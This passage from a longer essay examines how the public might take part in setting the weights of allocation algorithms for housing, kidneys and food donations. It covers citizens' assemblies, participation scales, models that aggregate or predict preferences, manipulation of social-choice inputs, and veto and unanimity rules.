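Some writers want more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes this demand. He argues that it has weak grounds, and that wider participation duplicates existing institutions and uses up resources in ways that create new injustices. He also thinks public participation has moral blind spots and is the wrong remedy for the injustices its supporters care about.

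*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out Himmelreich's argument that the grounds for participation in AI are weak, then replies to it. Participation takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercive power or pervasive effects on people's lives could provide one, but Himmelreich thinks AI adds neither. On this view, AI is coercive only where the state was already coercive, as in courts and public administration, and its pervasive effects come from the social structures around it.

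Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts all use it. They rely on Gabriel, who argued in a 2022 essay that the moral properties of algorithms come from the social systems they are part of. For the same reason, they say, nobody can separate the software's effects from those of the society. They concede that involving everyone is neither practical nor desirable, and would involve representative groups instead.

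On the algorithms discussed here, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Himmelreich lists public administration among the places where coercion already exists, so his argument does not excuse a county from democratic control of its housing score. He denies only that the software creates a *new* demand for such control. He would make administrative and executive bodies more democratic, and a rule that reserves a quarter of the kidney network's board for patients, donors and their families is arguably such a reform. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* contrasts his reliance on existing political institutions with more radical proposals, which would also bring democracy into the companies that develop AI. Those proposals would change little about Allegheny's weights, which a county team sets itself.

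His point about redundancy is harder to accept in practice. Allegheny already had an elected government when an internal team gave homelessness half of the score. Existing institutions may have formal authority over a decision even though the people in them never learn that it involved a choice of values.

Himmelreich's point about the burdens of consultation is stronger. The old rule stayed in force during the months the kidney committee spent on consultation. Meetings also favour people with time and confidence, and someone looking for a place to sleep that night has little of either.

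Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, think this way of counting costs and benefits leaves out people's desire for a chance to speak and some sign that the decision-maker is willing to consider their needs. Studies of legal procedures find that people care about this even when they lose. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups divided goods with the help of an algorithm. Explaining the algorithm's rules didn't make it seem fairer, but letting the groups discuss and change the division did, although 80 per cent of them changed nothing.

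Wielinga and Buijsman allow that the discussion may have mattered to people in itself, or may have convinced them that the algorithm had found the best division. Relying on people's sense of fairness is also risky, because an agency could give applicants a pleasant meeting without changing the algorithm's weights. Wielinga and Buijsman try to rule this out by requiring decision-makers to take people's views seriously, but an applicant will find it hard to check whether they have.

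### Parliament, expert council or citizens' assembly?

A representative group that sets the weights could be a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery (sortition) and usually balanced by age, sex and other traits. They hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. The table compares an assembly with the two better-known options.

| | Elected parliament or county board | Appointed expert council | Citizens' assembly |
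|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Voters choose the members | Ministers or officials choose them | A public body convenes it and a lottery picks the members |
| Accountability | Voters can remove members | Whoever appointed them can remove them | Members go home afterwards, and nobody can vote them out |
| Resemblance to the population | Weak | Usually weaker still | Strong on the traits that the lottery balances |
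| Competence | Broad, but with little time for any one formula | Deep on the facts | Depends on the briefing and the time allowed |

An assembly's main advantage is that it resembles the public. This relies on the assumption that a small representative sample can stand for the whole, which Revel and Pénigaud (2025) call the "microcosm hypothesis" in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. They discuss deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public fills in a questionnaire, learns about the issue, debates it and then answers the same questions again. The result shows what the public *would* think if it were better informed. An assembly therefore has the same weakness as a veil of ignorance, because most of the people it represents haven't agreed to anything.

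The sample is also small. If 100 members drawn purely at random vote 55 to 45 for giving homelessness half the score, the usual margin of error is about 10 points either way, so a majority of the county might still oppose it. Members who debate influence one another, which makes the vote an even less reliable measure of the county's opinion. And people who accept an invitation to spend several weekends on a housing formula probably differ from those who decline.

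A randomly selected assembly can leave out small groups altogether. If one adult in 500 is waiting for supportive housing, an assembly of 100 will include nobody from the queue about four times out of five. The organisers could reserve ten seats for people who have been homeless, but that would give them fifty times their share of the population. Reserving the seats makes sense if the assembly's job is to understand the problem, but would distort a vote meant to measure what the county wants. Some bodies avoid this conflict by representing only the people affected, as Amsterdam's participation council does for residents on benefits.

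*AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the emphasis on deliberation and sortition more generally, and argues that lasting publics and their effect on collective behaviour matter more. The kidney debate partly supports this. The polycystic kidney disease foundation could still object when the committee published its revised formula years after the Dallas meeting, by which time an assembly that had met there would have long since disbanded.

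None of the three bodies can justify its own rules from scratch. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem. A vote needs rules about who votes and how, and some people could reasonably reject those rules. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people who disagree deeply may agree only on something too vague to guide a machine. "Help the people in greatest need" would probably pass in any county, but a programmer couldn't use it to decide whether applicant A or applicant B gets the home.

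They end by recommending hybrids, and the distinction between facts and weights suggests how one might work. Analysts calculate how several sets of weights would affect different groups. An assembly with reserved seats hears from the analysts and the people affected, then chooses a set. The elected government adopts the choice or publishes its reasons for refusing. Voters can then punish the government for the result, which they can't do to an assembly. Whoever picks the sets of weights for the assembly to compare would still have power, so the assembly should be able to ask for others.

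### How much power has the public really received?

An agency can hold an assembly and ignore its conclusions. Sherry Arnstein described this problem in 1969 with a "ladder" of participation, which Maas and Moreno Inglés recommend for AI. On the lowest rungs officials educate or manipulate people, on the middle rungs they consult people without having to act on what they hear, and on the highest rungs people share or control the decision. Maas and Moreno Inglés add that real control would include the option to refuse a system altogether, which organisers often leave off the agenda.

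Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a more precise scale. Their Democracy Levels framework records which parts of a decision an authority has transferred to a democratic process. They modelled it on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control also passes in stages from one driver to another. Their own example is a set of rules about persuasion by AI, but the levels are easy to apply to Allegheny's weights:

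| Level | What it would mean for the housing score |
|---|---|
| L0 | The department sets the weights by itself |
| L1 | The department asks an assembly for advice and interprets it as it likes |
| L2 | The assembly writes weights that take effect unless the department amends or rejects them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | The assembly's weights are binding if they are lawful and feasible |
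| L4 | A binding assembly meets automatically under conditions set in advance, such as any plan to reweight the score |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such assemblies take place |

The biggest step for most agencies is from L1 to L2, because the assembly must produce something software can use and the agency must state in advance its grounds for refusing it. Allegheny's focus groups in 2020 were at L1 at most. The kidney network's online exercise in 2022 was also at L1, since the answers informed the committee but didn't set any weight. The hybrid described above would put weights at L2 if the government had to follow a fixed procedure to refuse them.

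Ovadya and colleagues apply the scale to AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, published in 2023, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and evaluated principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and used them to train a research model. It later used one clause in training a model that it released, a modest effect but one that is easier to trace than the effects of most consultations. Ovadya and colleagues say the exercise was arguably at L1, and would have reached L2 if the company had fixed its criteria for editing and rejecting the principles beforehand.

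In their other main example, Meta, the body with more power is the less democratic one, so a body's level alone doesn't show how democratic it is. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at L4, though its advice on general policy is only at L1. The Board was not designed to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums are meant to be representative, but they are at L1 because they only inform the company.

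The framework also assesses the quality of a process, for example whether participants are representative, well informed and hard to manipulate, and whether the authority can legally bind itself. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the levels with a poor process, since it could bind an agency to a bad decision. A binding vote can also have little effect if its scope is narrow. An L3 assembly that may only choose between 45 and 55 per cent for homelessness has less influence than an L1 assembly that asks who should get homes and persuades the county to take its advice. The framework describes the scope of the decision separately, so a level means little without the scope.

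Several of the framework's creators work for organisations that promote or supply public deliberation, and two work at Meta, so they aren't neutral about either. But they do limit their proposal. They think the case for giving up power is strongest when a decision affects third parties, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the process. Allocating organs or housing meets all three conditions, while a minor software correction usually doesn't.

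### Who has to be represented?

Each of these bodies represents some group of people, and the choice of group can determine the result before anyone votes. In a democracy, the group is usually the citizens. Many writers on AI would include everyone the decision affects. For example, a migrant in a housing queue may have no vote in the county, but the score ranks her like everyone else.

The wider principle is attractive but hard to apply, because who is affected depends on what people decide and which options they consider. A committee that may only adjust the points for local patients affects people in one region, but if it may also consider national sharing, patients across the country could gain or lose. Counting everyone whom any possible option might affect would include almost the whole population, including taxpayers and people who might need a kidney one day.

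People also differ in how much they have at stake. If every adult in a county had an equal vote on the housing weights, people in the queue would have almost no influence over a rule that could decide where they sleep, but if only they could vote, they could commit everyone else's money. Wielinga and Buijsman draw on Iris Marion Young for a narrower test, by which a group should govern a system to the extent that the system shapes what the group's members can do. This suggests leaving the budget to voters and giving applicants much of the say over how the score ranks them. The test also makes recruitment important, because an assembly that recruits by posting letters to home addresses will miss most of the people whom a housing score governs.

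Children can't vote, and adults set their priority under the kidney rule. Parents can speak for them, as Grawe did for his daughters, but in a housing queue a parent's interests may differ from her child's. Allegheny's score counts a mother's night in jail as a harm, but not her child's lost school year. Teenagers could sit in an assembly themselves, but younger children need an advocate whose only job is to ask how each set of weights would affect them.

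Future people can't authorise anyone to represent them. Rawls hid from the parties which generation they belong to, so that nobody could favour their own. A real assembly could appoint someone to argue for future people, but no one could check that she had understood what they want. In Ashrafian's scheme, the contract also affects who those people will be, because changing when people form families changes which children are born.

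An expiry date is a more practical protection, since it lets later generations decide. If a kidney rule lapsed after ten years, people who became ill in the meantime could help write the next one. A ten-year limit would do little for a girl whose life course the state had chosen at birth, because she would still be too young to vote when the contract came up for renewal.

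## Should representative individuals decide, and can software stand in for them?

Ashrafian proposed "representative humans", whose choices stand in for everyone else's, as an alternative to a council. A county that used them could set the weights in its housing score without recruiting an assembly or asking anyone to give up several weekends. The stand-in might be a typical person, a statistical average, a random sample of people who answer separately, or a software model that predicts what people would choose. All are likely to cost less than a deliberative body, but each lacks something that such a body can provide.

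### What a stand-in leaves out

A typical resident of Allegheny County has a home and a working phone. She may want a fair housing score and still not realise that someone sleeping in a car could drop off the waiting list because their phone was stolen and staff couldn't reach them for 45 days. In an assembly, a member who had been homeless could tell her this.

An average is easier to find than a typical person because a spreadsheet can calculate it. Suppose five residents say homelessness should count for 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90 per cent of the housing score. The average is 40 per cent, which none of them proposed, and it discards their reasons. The resident who said 90 may know something that would change the others' minds, or she may have misread the question, but the average is the same in both cases.

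A random sample keeps the whole spread of opinion. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, compared with 10 for an assembly of 100, and no confident speaker can sway the rest. But a poll records people's views before they have heard from one another, so they have no chance to change one another's minds, as people did in the kidney debate.

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which produced rules for a language model, was a poll of this kind. Participants could propose principles and vote on them, but they had no way to negotiate. If 80 per cent approve a principle about protecting privacy and 80 per cent approve one about reporting danger, at least 60 per cent approve both. Yet the results don't show which principle should take priority when they conflict. An assembly could discuss such cases and write an exception.

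A predictive model's one advantage over all of these is that it can predict answers to new questions after the participants have left. But it can use only the considerations in its data. A model trained on other people's responses to LYFT would probably not have produced Clive Grawe's point about families like his.

### From pairwise answers to a vote by models

The best-known attempt to let such models vote began with self-driving cars. Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors imaginary accidents and asks which outcome they would choose. In a typical dilemma, a car with failed brakes can hit a wall and kill its three passengers, or swerve and kill an athlete and his dog, who are crossing on a red light. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18 million of these comparisons, from 1.3 million people, to build a system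 that could decide new cases. It works in four steps:

1. Each person compares pairs of outcomes, which differ in features such as the number of victims and their ages.
2. Software learns how much weight each person gives to each feature.
3. It combines everyone's weights into one summary model, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million separate models.
4. When a new dilemma arises, it uses the summary model to predict how people would vote and picks the winner.

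In the second step, the chance that a person prefers outcome x to outcome z is

Φ(β · (x − z))

where β is her list of weights, x and z are the features of the two outcomes, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If x scores 1 point more than z, she should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If it scores 3 points more, she should choose it 99.9 per cent of the time. The software looks for the weights that make her actual answers most likely.

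The third step matters more than the vote. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, with a summary model of this type, all the common voting rules accept the outcome with the highest score. The car therefore doesn't need to run an election in a split second, but the vote also can't help anyone whose views disappeared when the software combined the weights.

According to *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), a common way to combine people's preferences is to average them. Suppose 60 people favour outcome A by 1 point each and 40 favour outcome B by 3 points each. B is ahead by 0.6 points on average, so the system picks B. Its summary model predicts that 73 per cent of people prefer B, although 60 per cent prefer A.

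The points measure how consistently people answer, not how much the outcome matters to them, so this result can't be defended on the grounds that B's supporters care more. A person who always saves the younger victim will get larger weights than one who agonises over each case and sometimes changes her mind. Noothigattu and colleagues say that an ideal summary would reproduce the average of everyone's predicted votes, which in this example would put A ahead by 50.5 to 49.5. They found no straightforward way to calculate such a summary, so they used scores instead.

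A related problem arises in a study of kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to compare eight simplified types of patient, and used the answers to choose between sets of transplants that would help equally many people. They derived each type's weight from the probability that a worker would prefer it to another type. Noothigattu and colleagues object that if people prefer a younger patient to an older one 90 per cent of the time, it doesn't follow that treating the younger one is worth nine times as much.

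Researchers now call the general approach virtual democracy. Later work has looked at alternatives to averaging, including voting rules that give minorities a share of the decisions over time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* tests such rules on the Moral Machine data. It uses one model per country as the voters, because Noothigattu and colleagues had found that grouping people by country made predictions more accurate. But this grouping means that a person who disagrees with most of her compatriots no longer has a model of her own. The paper warns that its results don't show that such models are ready to automate moral reasoning.

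### Models that voted on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, gave virtual democracy a more practical test. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers, who might each handle more than 100 donations on a busy day, often chose recipients for convenience, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would mean longer drives for volunteers, so the charity needed to decide how much extra distance to accept.

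Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked on this for a year with 23 donors, volunteers, staff members and employees of recipient organisations. The factors came from earlier interviews and included distance, local poverty and the time since an organisation's last donation. Each participant first compared pairs of possible recipients, and software learned her weights from her choices. Those who wanted to could then write their own scoring rule, and answer more comparisons if writing it changed their minds. Finally, each participant looked at sample decisions from both models and chose the model that represented her better.

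For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. The models then vote by the Borda rule, under which the last place in a ranking earns no points, the next place up earns one, and so on. With three pantries, two models might vote like this:

| | First model | Second model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pantry B | 1 | 2 | **3** |
| Pantry C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

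Pantry B wins although only one model ranks it first. The dispatcher sees the recommendation with its score, its average rank in each group of participants and the features that made it stand out. This is more explanation than Allegheny's housing applicants receive. The dispatcher can also see when, for example, volunteers' models rank a recommendation lower than donors' models do.

Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and that they trusted the combined algorithm and thought it fair. In tests on past donations, the algorithm spread food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without making delivery less efficient. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions.

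These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group of volunteers. Only 15 of the 23 finished all the individual sessions, and all but one of the participants were white. Lee and colleagues also found that how people build a model may influence the beliefs it records. For example, someone may discover that she wants consistency when she writes a rule, but may never think about it if she only compares options.

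The largest gap is that none of the people who eat the food had a model. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know how the food reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. If clients don't know how the delivery system works, that is a reason to explain it to them, as Kuo and colleagues did with comic strips about a housing algorithm. Lee and colleagues say they want to include clients in future.

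### A language model that chooses between lives

Noothigattu's and Lee's systems needed people's answers before they could predict what they wanted. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it might be able to predict people's preferences without a new survey. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on whole life courses, which Ashrafian wants an AI to compare.

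The researchers wrote 28 life stories of a few paragraphs each, covering work, family, friendships, hobbies and death. The paper includes a sample story, not used in the study, about Mia, a folk musician from Tennessee who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers randomly varied each person's income, age at death between 60 and 90, and year of birth. They also randomly added a sentence about hardship at work or good health to some stories. They then showed people two stories at a time and asked which life they would prefer for themselves.

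The final sample of 2,907 American adults made 29,748 choices in spring 2025. Abdel Haq and colleagues weighted the answers to match the US population by age, gender, race, education and income. They gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and told it to answer as an adult American. In one version it had to answer immediately, and in another it could reason first. The human results weren't public at the time, so the model couldn't have copied them.

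Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 matched a person's choice about 66 per cent of the time when it answered immediately and 68 per cent when it reasoned first. So the model's answer predicts a person's choice better than another person's choice does.

The random changes to the stories also show how much each attribute counts. In the table, a value of 1 means the model's choices respond to a change as strongly as people's do.

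| | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Response to higher income | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Response to a longer life | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Response to hardship at work | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Value of a longer life in income, compared with people's | 44% higher | 126% higher |
| Value of avoiding hardship in income, compared with people's | 32% lower | 75% higher |

The last two rows come from dividing the response to longevity or hardship by the response to income. Dividing by income lets researchers express everything else in dollars. For good health and year of birth, people's answers were too noisy for a useful comparison.

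Abdel Haq and colleagues conclude that the immediate answers quantitatively replicate human preferences, because the differences in valuation are not statistically significant. This reading is generous, since the 95 per cent range for longevity runs from slightly below the human value to almost twice as high, and the data are therefore also compatible with a large error. The evidence is stronger for the stories as a whole. When the researchers valued each story's fixed content in units of income, the valuations from the immediate answers closely matched people's, with a slope of 1.00 and 84 per cent of the variation explained.

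Anyone using the valuations would have to choose a model, and the results vary a great deal. If people would give up $1,000 of annual income for an extra year of life, GPT-5.4's estimate would be about $1,440 without reasoning and $2,260 with it, while the estimate from the smaller GPT-4o mini would be about $280. GPT-5.4 with reasoning is the best of the three at predicting which life people choose, but its dollar estimate has the largest error, so an agency couldn't tell which valuation to trust by testing the models' predictions.

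*Living Large or Long?* (Luttmer, 2024), an abstract for the human survey that supplied the comparison, calls the value of longevity an important input to decisions about healthcare, the environment and safety. A health agency that took this value from a language model could change its priorities by changing one of the model's settings.

### What it means to predict a person better than another person does

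A model can predict your choice more accurately than another person's choice does, even if it has no information about you. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer life A to life B. A rule that always gives the answer "A" is right 70 per cent of the time. Using one random person's choice to predict another's is right only 58 per cent of the time, because both choose A in 49 per cent of pairs and both choose B in 9 per cent. The rule is more accurate overall, but it is wrong about everyone who prefers B.

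Abdel Haq and colleagues recognise the problem and try to separate random error in people's answers, real disagreement between people, and the model's knowledge of what most people want, which their headline result combines. To measure the error, they showed some participants the same pair of stories again about four weeks later. These participants repeated their earlier choice 74 per cent of the time, so the researchers estimate that about 30 per cent of answers are effectively random.

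After removing that randomness, they estimate that on average 80 per cent of people truly prefer one life in a pair and 20 per cent prefer the other. People's actual answers split 71 to 29, so a rule that always named the more popular life would match about 71 per cent of them, slightly more than GPT-5.4 does. The headline result therefore doesn't show that the model knows anything beyond the majority's view.

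Inferring the majority's view is still an achievement, since the model wasn't told it. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 did so correctly in 86 per cent of pairs when answering immediately and 92 per cent after reasoning. These estimates are so uncertain that either true rate could be below 70 per cent or as high as 100 per cent.

They also tried to make the model predict individuals' choices. They gave it each participant's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version added the participant's answers to eight questions, such as how important a long life was to them and how willing they were to take risks. The model's choices changed, but its agreement with people stayed between about 66 and 68 per cent, so the personal details don't seem to have helped it identify the dissenters. They write that their study cannot reveal the preferences of specific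 individuals.

A pair of example lives in the paper suggests what this might mean for someone with unusual tastes. Mia has an income of $83,000 and dies at 73. The other person is married, has an income of $124,000 and dies at 79. The paper includes summaries of the model's reasoning from four runs, and in all four the model favours the married life, mostly for its stability or income. A reader who would give up both for a life of music wouldn't be making a mistake, even if she were in the minority.

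If a state assigned life courses by majority choice, then in an average pair of lives, about one person in five would get the one she liked less. The average doesn't show whether these would be the same people each time. If they were, they would need a voting rule that protects dissenters, and a more accurate model of the majority would only make them lose more consistently.

### A prediction is not consent

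Even if a future model could predict every individual perfectly, it couldn't consent for them. You may know that your neighbour would lend you her car, but you still have to ask before you drive it away. Asking gives her the chance to refuse, set conditions or find out why you want it, which a correct prediction doesn't.

Predicted preferences are even further from consent when they are based on answers to a different question. Abdel Haq and colleagues asked people which life they would prefer *for themselves*. Someone who would trade income for a longer life hasn't agreed that the state may make that trade for her. She also hasn't said how to weigh a 60-year-old's years against a 30-year-old's, a comparison between people that the British liver score requires.

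WeBuildAI comes closer to consent because its participants knew what their models were for, helped to build them and chose between two versions. This is a bit like appointing a proxy to vote at a meeting, but people can usually replace a proxy who votes badly, and their own views change. If a model votes on someone's behalf for years, that person should be able to see how it voted, correct it and withdraw it. The food pantries' clients couldn't do any of this, even if the staff's models predicted well what the clients wanted.

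Predictions of people's views are more useful for preparing a decision than for making it. Abdel Haq and colleagues present language models as a complement to surveys, for example as a cheap way to test questions before paying for a representative sample. Allegheny could use a model to predict which outcomes people will disagree about, then ask applicants and voters about those outcomes.

### Whose views count, and who could manipulate the answer?

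All of these methods require decisions before anyone's views can count. Seth Baum (not Steingrüber's co-author) divides these decisions into standing, measurement and aggregation in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024). These decisions raise the same bootstrapping problem as the rules of a vote, because society has no combined values to consult until somebody has made them. The table applies the three categories to a housing score.

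| Choice | What somebody has to decide | How somebody could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Whether applicants, voters or both count | Include only people who are likely to agree, or keep opponents away |
| Measurement | Whether to use votes, pairwise comparisons or people's behaviour | Ask loaded questions, leave out options or spread false information |
| Aggregation | Whether to use an average, a majority or the Borda rule | Try several rules and adopt the one with the preferred result |

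Baum points out that each decision usually has several defensible answers, which makes manipulation hard to detect. Designers can pick a defensible method because it produces the result they want, then present it as the will of society. Outsiders can also interfere by hacking the system, feeding it misleading data or influencing the people who build it.

Participants can also manipulate the result by misreporting their views. In the example of the five residents, the average was 40 per cent. If the resident who wants 50 says 100 instead, the average rises to 50, the result she wants. Using the median, the middle answer, would remove this incentive, because it stays at 30 whether she says 50 or 100. This protection works for a single number, but Allegheny's score has four weights that must add up to 100 per cent, and four separate medians often won't. Baum cites Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite,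 who showed in the 1970s that under common conditions no voting system can remove the incentive to vote tactically.

Whoever draws up the list of options can change the result even if everyone votes honestly. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues that applies equally well to pantries, one voter ranks five options X, U, V, Y, W, and another ranks them Y, W, X, U, V. Under the Borda rule, X beats Y by 6 points to 5. If the organiser removes U and V, which neither voter ranked first, Y beats X by 3 to 2, although neither voter has changed her mind about X and Y. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that their summary model avoids such reversals under this rule. It can do this because it has already merged everyone's preferences into one set of weights. WeBuildAI keeps people's models separate, so the reversals can still happen there.

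Baum's most disturbing examples concern standing. A system that follows the values of everyone alive gives no weight to people a government has killed, so it could reward the government for killing those who disagree. He argues that past genocides of Indigenous peoples already bias any such count, because Indigenous values would otherwise have many more supporters. A milder version can arise without malice. A survey of everyone on the kidney waiting list leaves out the patients who died waiting, whom the existing rule served worst.

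Language models make it harder to check whose preferences are represented. The prompt in the life-preferences study specified that adult Americans' preferences should count, but the model's estimate of those preferences came from the text and feedback its developer had used to train it. Nobody chose the people who supplied that material to represent the country, and people who write little, such as many of those waiting for supportive housing, may have had little influence on the estimate.

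Baum uses "manipulation" broadly, so he doesn't think all of it is bad. The campaign for women's suffrage changed who had standing, and moral education changes the values a survey measures. Telling good influence from bad therefore requires an ethical standard from outside the system. An agency can at least make abuse harder by publishing its choices about standing, measurement and aggregation before it collects answers, so nobody can switch from the median to the average after seeing which gives homelessness more weight.

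## How much power to block should a person or a minority have?

However carefully an agency combines people's views, some people will reject the result. Ashrafian left open whether they should have a veto, and the answer depends on what they want to stop. A homeless applicant in Allegheny might want to refuse the flat the county offers her, to prevent the county from giving homelessness half the weight in everyone's score, or to stop it from ranking people by software at all.

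If a person vetoes her own housing assignment, she does little harm to others, because the flat goes to the next person on the list. Vetoing the general rule changes the order of the whole list and may leave someone else homeless. If she vetoes the use of any algorithm, the county has to allocate flats however it would without one.

### Refusing your own assignment

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) gives examples of choices that a majority should leave to the individual, such as the colour of her walls and whether she sleeps on her back or her belly. The course of her life seems to deserve at least as much protection. But Sen proves that protecting even a few personal choices can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should too.

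The standard example, which the economics website Econlib sets out, involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man may decide whether he reads the book. Prude won't, because he would rather nobody did. Lewd will, because he would rather read it than leave it unread. So Lewd reads the book, although both would prefer that Prude read it. A planner who tries to respect both their rights and their shared preference ends up with a circular ranking. Nobody reading beats Prude reading (Prude's choice), Prude reading beats Lewd reading (they both prefer it), and Lewd reading beats nobody reading (Lewd's choice).

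The problem arises because each man cares so much about what the other reads. An AI that looked only for arrangements everyone prefers would make Prude read the book. One reply is to let people apply the Pareto principle when they choose a code of rights, and then leave each person's protected choices alone. Another is to assume that people don't have such meddlesome preferences. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* casts doubt on whether the second reply is an easy solution for anyone who understands freedom as the philosopher Philip Pettit does, as independence from other people's power.

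A life course also differs from a bedroom wall because it can use up something other people need. In Ashrafian's two-route example, everyone assigned to the worse route would use a veto to leave it, which would undo the even split. The veto would protect nobody, since the people assigned to the worse route would bear 10 DALYs with or without it, and people would lose an average of 2.5 years of healthy life each.

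The veto looks much better in the version where five people in 100 each lose nine years of healthy life so that the other 95 can each gain half a year, because it would spare those five. A personal veto is therefore easiest to defend where an assignment would leave someone worse off than she would be without the scheme. It is still only a right to refuse, so an applicant who turns down one flat can't use it to claim somebody else's.

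### Requiring everyone's consent

If every person had a veto over the general rule, no rule could pass without unanimous consent. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell defended this approach for taxes in 1896. In *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958), the English translation of his essay, he describes it less as a new principle than as a method for securing whatever justice is attainable. He thought it a "blatant injustice" to make someone pay for an activity that doesn't serve her interests (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). *The Impossible Unanimity* (Filoso, 2026) explains that Wicksell saw taxation as coercion, legitimate only if it came from rules that free people could accept.

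According to *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)*, Wicksell assumed that proportional representation could produce a parliament resembling the population, so that unanimity among its members would roughly match unanimity among the public. He later settled for the consent of three-quarters or seven-eighths.

Buchanan and Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), analysed the trade-off behind that retreat. A person choosing a voting rule faces two kinds of cost. One is the harm she can expect when other people overrule her, which falls as the rule requires more people's consent. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* puts this cost at zero under unanimity, because she would block anything that harmed her. The other is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises as more people have to consent. She should prefer the rule with the lowest total. The figures below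 are invented, for a group of 100:

| People who must consent | Expected cost of being overruled | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 51 | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| 67 | 15 | 14 | 29 |
| 80 | 7 | 25 | 32 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

A two-thirds majority is the least burdensome rule here. If being overruled were three times as burdensome, the best of these rules would require 80 people to consent. Unanimity would be the least burdensome only if the burden of being overruled rose more than 25-fold.

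An AI that wrote a society's contract alone would belong in the first row. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock accept that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if only decision costs matter. But software could also make agreement easier, for example by finding compromises faster than a committee can. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that if decision costs became negligible, a rational person should always support unanimous consent. So on their theory, better AI could be a reason to ask more people for their consent rather than fewer.

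Faster software wouldn't stop people from holding out for a better deal, though. Suppose a new rule would be worth $1,000 to each of 100 people but needs all their signatures. The last person to sign could demand almost $99,000 from the other 99 and still leave them slightly better off than without the rule. Kidney patients can't sell their consent, but they could demand extra points for their own diagnosis. The others can't be sure whether someone who refuses is bluffing or really finds the rule unacceptable.

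Even honest disagreement will usually prevent unanimity in a large group. If each person independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a rule, five people will all accept it 59 per cent of the time, but 100 people will do so only about three times in 100,000. If only seven-eighths of those 100 people had to accept the rule, it would pass about 80 per cent of the time. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's student groups did agree unanimously on how to share income, but they usually had only five members.

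A veto also leaves a default in place. If Wicksell's parliament can't agree, taxpayers keep their money. An allocation rule has no such simple default, because kidneys keep arriving and somebody has to decide who gets them, so in practice the old rule stays in force. Under unanimity, anyone who benefited from the old US kidney rule could have blocked the 2014 reform, including people whose good healthcare had put them on the waiting list early. In Aipotue, the central islanders could block every contract that touched their wealth. Wicksell wrote that "there can be justice only among equals", a line Thomas quotes in an essay on him.

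The default also determines what people would gain by vetoing all algorithms. If applicants in Allegheny blocked the housing score, they might return to the old questionnaire, which tended to favour white clients. An agency could reduce the advantage of the status quo by, for example, letting the old rule lapse and holding a lottery among eligible applicants until people agreed on a new one. In the student experiments, a group that failed to agree got an income distribution at random, so nobody could protect an existing advantage by refusing to agree.

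### Giving a minority a share of the veto

Under a seven-eighths rule, 88 people in 100 can overrule the other 12, and can overrule the same 12 every time. Social choice theorists, who study how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions, have developed a different protection that lets a group remove the options it likes least, but not every option it dislikes.

According to *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), Dennis Mueller introduced "voting by veto" in 1978 to protect individuals from unfair treatment. In a simple version, three people start with four plans, each strikes out one in turn, and the group adopts the plan that remains. Hervé Moulin extended the idea to groups in 1981. A group's *veto power* is the share of the options it can exclude regardless of what everyone else says. Moulin proposed that this share should match the group's share of the population,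 so that a fifth of the people could exclude up to a fifth of the options. He showed that if groups had more veto power than this, they would sometimes exclude every option.

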